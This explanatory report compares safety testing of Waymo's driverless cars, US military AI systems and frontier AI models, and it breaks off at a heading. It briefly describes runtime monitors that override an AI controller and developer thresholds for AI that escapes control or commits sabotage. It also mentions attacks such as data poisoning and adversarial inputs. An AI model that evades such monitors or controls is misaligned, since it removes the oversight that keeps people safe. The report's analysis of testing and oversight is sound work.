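Developers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the car or by excluding the conditions in which they occur from its operating domain. They have to search for unknown ones by driving on roads and running varied simulations. A list of scenarios contains only known ones, so a car can pass every test on it and still be dangerous.

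### How Waymo tests collision avoidance

Waymo's collision avoidance testing covers conflicts someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light. It assumes the car's own equipment works, and other tests cover faults.

#### Finding the scenarios

The team starts with a structured vocabulary of road users, positions, manoeuvres and road features, and combines the terms systematically. It drops combinations that lie outside the domain or can't lead to a conflict, then adds complications such as a blocked view, a steep slope or low sun. It checks the resulting set against national crash databases, videos of human crashes and near-crashes, and Waymo's own recordings.

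Testing every combination of speed, angle and vehicle colour would take far too long, so the team picks representative cases. It concentrates on cases of medium difficulty, because a conflict that any attentive driver would avoid or that nobody could avoid doesn't distinguish a good system from a poor one.

#### Simulating them

Most simulations start from sensor recordings made on a closed track, where drivers and mannequins act out the conflict. Engineers can then move the other road user or change its speed to make the case harder. If staging a scene would be too dangerous or impractical, they generate the sensor data artificially. The candidate software runs on the recorded or artificial data, with delays to match the time each software component would need to compute on the road.

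To check the simulator, the team repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one, so that any error makes the software look worse. The real car can safely hit only soft targets, such as mannequins, and high-speed crashes between vehicles are the hardest to stage, so the check gives much less support to simulations of those crashes.

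#### The attentive driver

The benchmark, called NIEON, is a model of a driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict when it begins. Its response time grows with the time the surprise takes to unfold:

response time = a + b × unfolding time

The team can make the benchmark stricter by lowering *a*, which shortens the simulated driver's response time. At 30 mph, a response 0.2 seconds faster starts the braking 2.7 metres sooner. Waymo uses a lower *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. The simulated driver also has an advantage over any real driver, because it tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and only the best outcome counts.

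In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it was in the responding role. It is therefore a harder standard to meet than the average human driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

#### Passing

The team sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and also into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every group, Waymo's software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the benchmark. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury is at least 5% for a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child pedestrian, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

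Grouping the scenarios prevents good results with cars from offsetting bad results with cyclists, but results within a group can still offset each other. If the software and the benchmark each collide in 20 of 100 scenarios in a group, the software passes even if an attentive driver would have avoided several of its collisions. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the score can't be converted into a crash rate.

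For San Francisco and central Phoenix, the team ran more than 13,000 scenarios, then repeated them all in simulated light fog. The software met the criteria, though Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, do not give the scores. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, the new version had more simulated collisions than its predecessor. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The team judged the new behaviour safer and did not change the software. That may well be right, but the collision count needed human interpretation before it was useful.

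#### Checking the coverage

The team then checked the list for gaps by reviewing 419 events from road testing. In each event, a test driver had taken over, and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed in a conflict that someone else had started. The list did not cover 106 of the events (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. The team added scenarios for the missing events.

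The result suggests that a list built from years of data had substantial gaps in a new city. It doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary driving was untested, because the events were difficult moments. Kusano and colleagues argue that the process converges on a representative set. One batch of events can't show this, because the team used that batch to fill the gaps. The claim would be much stronger if, for example, 10% of a second batch and 4% of a third were uncovered.

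### Approving a release

In Waymo's most recent account of its release decision, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
| --- | --- |
| System safety | Hazards from faults, weak specifications and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible and how harmful an attack would be |
| Verification and validation | Requirements that have not passed their tests, and the risk they leave |
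| Collision avoidance | Results against the attentive driver model |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against human rates |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Scenario scores and rates of rule-breaking |
| Vulnerable road users | All results involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
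| High severity | Scenarios that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring of live service, with the power to suspend it |

Each method has an owner, who reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and the final judgement is qualitative, although single events have blocked releases.

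The board can also exclude a condition such as dense fog from the release, update the fleet in stages, cap the total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. A cap limits the harm if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the highest rate consistent with the evidence is one serious crash per five million miles. With a cap of one million miles, the expected number of serious crashes is at most 0.2, and the board can use the early results to set the next cap.

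Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't compare Waymo's results with a target, as they could compare IDx-DR's 87.2% sensitivity with the 75% that its trial had to rule out. The people who test the reasoning behind the process are separate from those who run it, but they also work for Waymo.

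### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Instead of examining a company's methods, a sceptic could ask it to drive until the record speaks for itself. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how long that would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the same rate, a driverless car's chance of a record without deaths would fall to 5% after

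n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

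Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to the 275 million-mile benchmark, but the benchmark applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in deaths alone.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had over 1,000 over the same distance. Treating the human rate as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%, so chance can't explain it. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%, or roughly three crashes instead of 58.

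The human rate is an estimate, however, because police never hear about many human crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark to match. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's cars also sometimes drive with nobody inside to hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted about the IIHS study. This probably explains little of the gap, because crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and airbags in Waymo's cars deploy even when the cars are empty.

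IIHS researchers independently reached a similar result for about 50 million of the miles. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, and 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes that the researchers selected by reading reports. If they had counted twice as many crashes as reportable, the figure would have been 36%. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the summary, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

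#### Changing software

The 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions of the software. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would make the estimates less precise. The total is good evidence about the versions that drove most of the miles, but weaker evidence about the version released next month.

At the old rate, a new version would have about seven injury crashes in its first 10 million miles. If it were twice as dangerous, it would have about 13. An alarm set at 12 crashes would catch the worse version about 69% of the time, but only after most of the harm had occurred. Ten million miles would provide almost no evidence about the death rate. The case for a new version therefore depends largely on simulation and on its similarity to earlier versions. The road record helps show whether Waymo's past predictions were reliable.

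#### Routes that are not random

Waymo's cars go where customers want to go, within a domain that Waymo chose, so a human crash rate used as a benchmark should be weighted to match where the cars drive. For example, if human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A fleet that did 80% of its driving downtown should have to beat 5.2 instead. Comparing every fleet with 2.8 would be unfair to that one and would give an unfair advantage to a fleet that avoided downtown.

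Waymo corrects for this by weighting the human crash rate according to where its cars drive. It can't do the same for time of day because it lacks suitable data on human mileage. The cities in the analysis get little snow, and the 82% figure covers only surface streets, not freeways.

### The freeway bar of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Separately, a Waymo car seemed to try to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's DMV barred the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard" to people working in construction zones.

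Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where Waymo had offered these rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

By November, construction closures were a known hazard in the terms of ISO 21448 and were probably on Waymo's scenario list. Waymo's cars had driven into active construction zones on 18 May, the DMV had imposed restrictions, and Waymo had taken corrective action. A news report linked by KQED describes a June recall of nearly 4,000 cars to stop them from entering highway construction zones.

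Waymo does not seem to have published which closures it tested or how the cars performed, so several explanations are possible. The tested closures may have looked different from the one on Route 101. The simulator may have shown the cones or signs more clearly than the sensors detected them on the road. The software may have passed with a small error rate that became visible only once the fleet had encountered enough closures. If cars handled 99.5% of closures correctly and encountered 1,000 of them, they would enter about five. Waymo may also have known about the remaining risk and accepted it.

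"Construction closure" is one entry on a scenario list but covers thousands of layouts, with different cones, lighting, signs and traffic. Passing a few representative cases is weak evidence about the rest, as with any model tested on one image per class. A stronger criterion would specify a failure rate and a sample. For example, driving into none of 3,000 varied closures would support a failure rate below one in a thousand. Three cars entering the same closure would count as roughly one failure, because they probably ran the same software and misread the same scene.

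The rule for passing a test matters as much as the list of scenarios. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone would pass a test that only counts collisions. Waymo's collision avoidance tests would also be unsuitable for finding this fault, because the car itself creates the conflict. Of the twelve release criteria, the one on rules of the road fits best, but the rate of violations Waymo allows isn't public.

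The DMV responded by shrinking the domain in which Waymo may operate. This protects road workers even if nobody yet understands the cause, and it leaves city service running. The restriction lasts until Waymo demonstrates that its correction works. That will be hard to do convincingly without a sample size and an error limit, especially because the measures taken since May did not prevent a recurrence.

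### Better than average, or free of unreasonable risk?

Waymo's standard for release is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase that industry standards and regulators also use. The main alternative is a positive risk balance, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes as the requirement that using the system reduces risk on average.

Outsiders can check whether a driverless car is safer than the average human driver, which is an advantage of using that as the criterion. There is also a humanitarian argument for it. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

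But a car that is safer than the average driver can still be more dangerous than a good driver. Suppose impaired and distracted driving causes half of all deaths in 10% of the miles. Attentive drivers would then have 56% of the average death rate, and a car 20% safer than average would be about 44% more dangerous than they are. A car could also meet the criterion while shifting risk from passengers to cyclists. Waymo's record shows no sign of this, since injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists.

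UN and EU rules on automated vehicles avoid part of this problem by defining unreasonable risk as more risk than a competently and carefully driven car would pose. The UN rule for automated lane keeping also bans collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes turning this ban into pass or fail tests for individual scenarios. Nolte and colleagues discuss a broader criticism by Philip Koopman and William Widen, who argue that safety should not be reduced to net harm. The DMV's order fits their view because the agency responded to a recurring behaviour instead of waiting for an injury rate.

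"Unreasonable" is harder to define than "average", and the company usually decides what it means. Salem and colleagues note that EU rules require the manufacturer to set its own acceptance criteria. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show readiness. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, also found no generally effective way to decide when a system is "safe enough".

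Favarò and colleagues argue persuasively that overall crash rates and behaviour in single events should not be treated as alternatives. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) also recommends separate criteria for total risk and for risk in particular scenarios. A car could meet one and fail the other. Before release, a car has no driverless record to compare with the human average, so its crash rate can only be predicted. Waymo's twelve criteria include evidence on both overall risk and single events, but without the numerical targets outsiders can't tell how much risk the company considers reasonable.

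## Military systems: from tests of the model to tests in operation

Military testers have to assume that an enemy will study a system, hide from it and feed it false information, whereas other road users sometimes surprise a driverless car but rarely try to defeat it. Military testers also can't build up millions of miles of ordinary use before the system is needed, so they rely on exercises, test ranges and simulation.

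### Developmental and operational testing

The US Department of Defense divides testing into two kinds. Developmental testing, which is mostly verification, runs throughout design. It helps engineers improve the system and checks it against technical specifications and the contract, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), from a National Academies study of AI testing in the Air Force. Operational testing is mostly validation. Typical users work with the system in realistic conditions, and testers find out whether the unit using it can do its job.

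Different organisations run the tests of the model and the tests in operation. Each US military service has an operational test agency, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office Congress created in 1983, oversees the most important programmes. This separation gives the final judgement to people who did not build the system.

Three Department of Defense documents apply this division to AI. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) advises government teams on developmental testing. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers systems that act physically without continuous human control. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures that operational testers must follow.

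The manual, as issued in December 2024, leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The February guidebook introduces both but defers fuller treatment to later editions. In their June 2025 briefing, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) invited testers to help with a second version.

### Why testers can't cover everything

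Aircraft testers fly at selected altitudes and speeds and estimate performance in between. This works because performance mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know where it doesn't, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook points out that no theory predicts where a machine-learning model's performance will change abruptly. Its failures can be scattered among conditions it handles well.

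Suppose an image classifier finds 92% of vehicles from 1,000 metres up and 90% from 2,000 metres. At 1,500 metres it could find only 60%, rather than the 91% or so a tester would expect, if vehicles at that height appear at a size that was rare in the training images. Testing at more heights helps, but ten conditions with five settings each already give almost ten million combinations.

Opacity is another obstacle, because a vision model can have hundreds of millions of parameters with no plain meaning. The guidebook also lists dependence on training data and frequent new versions, two problems familiar from civilian AI.

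The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A planned statistical experiment can estimate the average. To find the worst cases, testers use each result to choose the next test. If the classifier misses a truck in light shade, they might deepen the shade or turn the truck until they know the range of conditions that cause misses.

### A vehicle classifier in four kinds of test

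In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2024), published frameworks for four overlapping kinds of testing. The failures below are invented:

| Kind of test | Question | Example measures | A failure the other tests could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Are the trained model's outputs right on new data? | Accuracy, precision, recall | The model misses vehicles in snow, and the field exercise takes place in summer |
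| Human-systems integration | Can people use the system well? | Workload, trust compared with performance | Analysts stop looking at images the model hasn't marked |
| Systems integration | Does the model work with the other hardware and software? | Delay, reliability, compatibility | Marks reach the map too late and point to the wrong place |
| Operational | Does the unit succeed in realistic conditions? | Vehicles reported, false reports | An enemy's decoys keep the analysts busy |

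A hypothetical tool can go through all four. A drone photographs an area, a classifier marks images that seem to contain military vehicles, and an analyst checks the marked images and reports what is there. The analyst can also look through the unmarked images.

#### The model

The developers test the classifier on 20,000 images, of which 1,000 contain a vehicle. It correctly marks 930 of those and wrongly marks 190 of the other 19,000, so its accuracy is 98.7%. Its recall, the military testers' usual word for sensitivity, is 93%. Its precision, the share of marks that are correct, is 83%.

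How reliable these figures are depends on where the images came from. Besides the usual training and validation data, the Department of Defense manual requires two test sets. Developers share the first with the government's testers so that both evaluate the model in the same way. Developers never see the second, independent set, which has no images in common with the other datasets and includes conditions absent from the training data. Under the manual, this set should also grow over time.

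Choosing those conditions is difficult. Testers learn little about how a model will perform in new places from a good score on images that are nearly the same as its training images, and they may learn nothing useful from a failure on images that are completely different. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook mentions several experimental measures of similarity, including set difference combinatorial coverage, which is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another.

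For example, suppose the characteristics are terrain (desert, forest, snow), light (day, night) and vehicle (truck, missile launcher). There are 16 possible pairs of values from different characteristics. If the area of operations has all 16 pairs, but the training images include no snow at night and no launchers in snow, then 2 of the 16 pairs, or 12.5%, are missing, and the testers know which images to collect. However, the result would still be 12.5% if leaving out those two pairs did no harm, and the measure doesn't cover characteristics that nobody listed, such as mud on the vehicles.

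#### The analyst

CDAO's framework for human-systems integration groups 13 concepts by US Air Force officer John Boyd's model of decision-making, in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. Seven concern whether users understand the situation and the tool, including the tool's limits. Three others, trust, workload and unexpected behaviour, affect the decision to use the tool. The last three are the division of tasks between person and machine, ease of use, and the quality of training.

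Testers can check whether analysts know the tool's limits by showing them new scenes and asking where it will fail. Trust is well calibrated when analysts rely on the tool as much as its performance deserves, so testers compare reliance with performance across conditions instead of just asking whether analysts like the tool. The framework calls for assessing training on representative troops, because engineers and hand-picked "golden" crews would do too well. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, CDAO found no ready-made measurement for explanations of the AI's outputs or for unexpected behaviour.

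For the vehicle tool, the important result is the share of vehicles that the analyst reports. Let r be the classifier's recall, a the share of correctly marked vehicles that the analyst confirms, and b the share of unmarked vehicles that the analyst finds anyway. Then

share reported = r × a + (1 − r) × b

In a trial with the developers' images, the tool marks 93% of the vehicles (r). Analysts report 85% of the marked vehicles (a) and 20% of the unmarked ones (b), or 80% of all vehicles, compared with 75% without the tool. The tool helps, but less than its recall suggests. Analysts miss most of the unmarked vehicles because these are harder to spot and because analysts who rely on the marks look less carefully at everything else.

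The same formula gives the recall at which the tool stops being useful. Setting the share reported equal to 75% gives

r = (0.75 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20) = 0.85

Below about 85%, analysts would do better without it, assuming they keep working in the same way.

#### The integrated system

CDAO recommends adding an AI component to a larger system in small steps and testing after each one. Testers examine functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability (whether the parts exchange information correctly). An engineer may have to shrink the model to fit the drone's computer, and the Department of Defense manual requires testers to consider how that affects the model's performance.

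Suppose the drone's camera processes colours slightly differently from the cameras that took the training images. Analysts don't notice, but the classifier's recall falls to 82%. If the contract requires 80%, the classifier still passes. But at 82% recall, the formula gives a reporting rate of 73%, which is worse than analysts achieve alone. The unit would be better off without the tool, even though the model, the analysts and the integrated software would each have passed a test.

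Timing can cause a different failure. If the drone flies at 30 metres a second and the software attaches each mark to the drone's position three seconds later, the mark is 90 metres off. This error would not affect the classifier's recall on stored images.

#### Operation against an opponent

In the operational test, ordinary analysts work a night shift over a real radio link while an opposing force hides its vehicles under nets and sets out decoys. The tool's recall falls to 50%. The analysts, short of time, confirm 80% of the vehicles it marks correctly and find 10% of those it misses, so they report 45% of all vehicles. A second group without the tool reports 60%.

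| Test | Classifier's recall | Vehicles reported with the tool | Vehicles reported without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 93% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Human-systems integration | 93% | 80% | 75% |
| Systems integration | 82% | 73% (calculated) | 75% (from the earlier trial) |
| Operational | 50% | 45% | 60% |

Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem. If only 100 of 100,000 images contain a vehicle, and the classifier marks 50 of those and 1.2% of the rest as containing one, its accuracy is 98.8%, slightly better than on the original test set, even though 24 of every 25 marks are wrong.

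The operational test is the most realistic of the four and often the least precise. With only 40 vehicles for each group to find, the 95% interval for the 15-point difference would run from 37 points worse with the tool to 7 points better, so the testers could not rule out chance. Having both groups search for the same vehicles would help narrow the interval, but a precise estimate could still require hundreds of staged vehicles, which few programmes can afford. The earlier results make the finding more credible because they supply a mechanism, having already shown that recall below about 85% makes the tool counterproductive.

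An enemy might also do more than use nets and decoys. The manual's rules for live fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack, cover tampering with the training data, crafting inputs to deceive the model and querying it to extract information.

### Bringing testers in before the contract

The mistake in the example was the 80% requirement, which a test at the end could reveal but not prevent. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook addresses such problems by involving testers early, while developers are still choosing the data and commanders are working out how troops will use the system.

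Testers can then ask for testable requirements. For example, "The tool shall help analysts find vehicles in all weather" is too vague to measure. A testable version would name the vehicles, weather and users, set the minimum share of vehicles the tool must report, and limit false reports per hour. It would also require a comparison with analysts working without the tool.

The guidebook warns against fixing the evaluation criteria in a contract too soon, because model development involves repeated trial and revision. This advice conflicts somewhat with the principle of setting acceptance criteria before testing. A team can reconcile the two by revising its criteria between rounds of testing and freezing them before each round that counts toward acceptance.

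Contracts also determine what testers can examine. According to the guidebook, standard clauses on "data" may not cover a model's training and test data, and those on "software" may not cover the model itself. A government team without rights to the data and the model may be able to test only the complete system. It could see that the classifier missed a launcher, but not check whether the training images included any launchers. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that contractors disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't encounter "hidden AI".

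Early data checks cover wrong labels, missing conditions, unwanted bias and signs of tampering. Testers still rely mostly on expert judgement to decide whether the data match the places where troops will operate, because good measures are lacking. Simulation can fill some gaps, but a simulated scene may look right to an officer and still lack some faint texture that the classifier depends on, so testers need real images to check the simulation.

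### What formal methods can prove about a trained model

Formal methods use mathematics to establish whether something has a precisely stated property. A proof can cover every input in a range, not just the inputs that somebody tested.

A very small classifier is enough to show how this works. Suppose it uses the brightness of two patches of an image, x and y, and marks a vehicle when

score = 0.8x − 0.5y + 0.1

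is above 0.30. For an image with x = 0.65 and y = 0.30, the score is 0.47. Could a change of up to 0.05 in either brightness remove the mark? The score is lowest when x falls to 0.60 and y rises to 0.35, which gives 0.405. No change within those limits can remove the mark, although there are infinitely many of them.

A real network has many layers, and one approach passes the possible range of each value through them, as above. The calculated ranges tend to become too wide because the method treats values as independent when they move together, so it may fail to prove something true. More exact approaches work through the ways each unit can behave. A common type of unit outputs either zero or its input, so 50 of them have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion. Verification tools can rule out most of these without checking each one, but the work still grows quickly with the size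 of the network.

The Department of Defense's AI guidebook cites Neurify, a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 units. The result is from 2018, so it is a poor guide to how large a network can be verified now, but large language models are several orders of magnitude larger than that network.

Testers also can't prove that the classifier marks every military vehicle, because nobody knows how to define "military vehicle" as a formula over pixels. They can instead prove that small changes to a particular image don't alter the output. If the classifier mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher, such a proof would show only that it still makes the mistake when the image changes slightly. A net over a vehicle changes far more of the image than most proofs allow. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, and testers must redo the proof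 after retraining the model.

Formal methods are easier to apply to the ordinary code around the model. Engineers can prove that a conversion program always produces the format the classifier expects, or that two processes can never block each other forever. If that code had included a precise rule for matching marks to positions, a proof might have caught the three-second error.

### Systems that act on their own

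The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook does not cover the vehicle tool, because the tool only advises an analyst, but it would cover a drone that used the classifier's marks to choose its own route. When no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards designers, developers and testers, according to the guidebook. The developmental test office held its first workshop on this problem in 2015, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems*.

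One of the guidebook's methods is runtime assurance, in which simpler software watches a complicated controller and takes over when necessary. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres a second towards a boundary it must not cross, and can slow down by 4 metres a second every second. It needs

20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres

to stop. A monitor that starts braking at 50 metres plus a margin for delay can keep the drone inside, whatever the AI decides. Engineers can prove this about the monitor without understanding the AI. Testers then concentrate on the assumptions, by trying strong tailwinds, weak brakes and jammed satellite navigation.

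Autonomous weapons face extra reviews under Directive 3000.09, one before formal development and another before fielding. In the first, reviewers check, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time the commander intended or else stop or seek further orders. The time limit is fairly easy to turn into a test case, but "appropriate judgement" is much harder, because an operator who approves every target within two seconds may not be exercising any judgement.

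### Do testers have the people and tools?

Critics argue that the department's policies have moved ahead of its ability to carry them out. CNAS recommends turning principles such as "equitable" into quantities that testers can measure. For the vehicle classifier, that might mean similar false-alarm rates in regions where civilians drive different kinds of trucks. CNAS also wants the department to provide shared, validated simulation tools, so that programmes don't each have to build their own.

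A shortage of people is another bottleneck. Jon Elliott, CDAO's head of testing when the office was new, told DefenseScoop, a trade news site, that the Department of Defense would struggle to find enough qualified testers. The National Academies called earlier Air Force testing "notoriously under-resourced" and concluded in 2023 that the service could not yet incorporate AI successfully. The department's AI guidebook says that many programmes lack the time, money or staff to test AI under the wider range of conditions it requires, and that test ranges may need changes to be realistic for AI. Much of this evidence is at least two years old, so it supports the existence of a shortage better than any estimate of its current size.

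There are serious reasons to test quickly. Troops keep using the older tool until testing ends, and a classifier trained on last year's vehicles and camouflage may be out of date when it arrives. Before the CNAS study, Congress had already asked a Defense Science Board task force (2024) to find ways to make testing more efficient and to review the offices that oversee it. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose an assurance process meant to field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. CNAS would relax some test safety rules for uncrewed systems because a crash during a test puts fewer lives at risk.

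Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, gave the opposing argument at the launch of the CNAS report. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he warned that a race with China could lead the military to discover on the battlefield that its systems don't work as intended. DOT&E had similarly warned in a 2023 briefing that the services might field AI before testers could define adequate testing.

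Fielding a system early and learning from use is a reasonable compromise when its users can see its errors. The vehicle tool is a bad candidate because users would not notice the vehicles it missed unless someone checked a sample of unmarked images. Patients missed by IDx-DR would go unnoticed in a similar way.

The Pentagon has since given more weight to speed. In May 2025, two months after the CNAS report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support. He said the cut would remove duplicated work that the law did not require. The services' own agencies still carry out operational testing, but they belong to the services that want the systems. A smaller DOT&E also has fewer people to question a weak test plan or notice that supposedly independent images came from the developer.

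In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aims to put new commercial models into military use within 30 days of their public release. Most of those models are generative, which the 2024 manual left out. Testers can run an existing set of automated tests in 30 days, but they would hardly have time to write a new set, train representative users and stage an exercise against an opponent.

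## Frontier models: risk thresholds, evaluations and release decisions

The commercial models that the Pentagon wants to field within 30 days of release have already gone through their developers' own tests. Developers call the most capable general-purpose models of the day frontier models. Companies that build them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, publish safety frameworks that explain how they test for the most severe risks and act on the results. These frameworks cover disasters, such as a biological weapons attack, and leave everyday errors to other policies.

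### A short register of severe risks

An AI company's safety framework resembles a risk register with only a few entries. For each risk, the company defines a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for the risk to become serious. The company evaluates new models against the threshold, and those that cross it need stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated comparison by the research group METR, lists nine companies whose policies contain such thresholds, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

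Every entry would get the worst impact rating, so multiplying likelihood by impact would add little. Capability is a rough guide to likelihood, but the chance of an attack also depends on how many people would attempt one and whether the safeguards would stop them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version (April 2025), sets the company's own thresholds, High and Critical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) sorts capabilities into three tiers and describes how the company meets Californian and European law.

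| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's governance framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Known weapons in tier 2, novel ones in tier 3 |
| AI that escapes human control | AI that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Three tiers of autonomy and deception, mostly still exploratory |
| AI that does AI research | AI that could replace all the company's researchers, or double the pace of progress | Treated as part of loss of control |
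| Response to a serious risk | The company's own planned safeguards, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry | No deployment if the residual risk is unacceptable |

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now publishes industry-wide recommendations that it does not commit to following alone. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. That is plausible, but the change weakens thresholds as acceptance criteria, because a model can cross one and go on sale without all the measures Anthropic thinks the risk calls for. OpenAI's rule sounds firmer, but OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable and calls its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold a "holistic judgment".

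Neither company gives outsiders many numbers to check. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to METR's comparison, xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. A fixed score is harder to reinterpret after the results, but it is useful only if the benchmark measures the danger.

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. For the most capable models, the code asks developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must define risk tiers, decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The code also calls for independent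 outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Developers set the level of each tier themselves, much as EU rules let carmakers set their own acceptance criteria.

OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation yet. It argues that monitoring after release addresses this risk better than testing the model beforehand. That may be right for a campaign involving thousands of accounts, but relying on monitoring means the first evidence of harm comes from live use.

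### Describing a model without an intended use

A frontier model can tutor children, write software and discuss chemistry, so, unlike IDx-DR, it has no single intended use. Developers can still describe what the model has access to and which safeguards apply to it.

The same model can have different access at different stages. During research at OpenAI, a model works in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Tests in the isolated environment are therefore weak evidence of what the model might do with that access.

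Developers also need to test a model's capabilities without the filters that block dangerous requests, because someone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) could run it without those filters. They then need to test the filters separately.

The hardest part to describe is how skilfully people will use the model. Users find better prompts and connect the model to better tools after release, so OpenAI treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound. A user who can recognise a correct answer can also keep trying until the model produces one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's change log that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts.

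### Biological weapons: from a threat model to a trial

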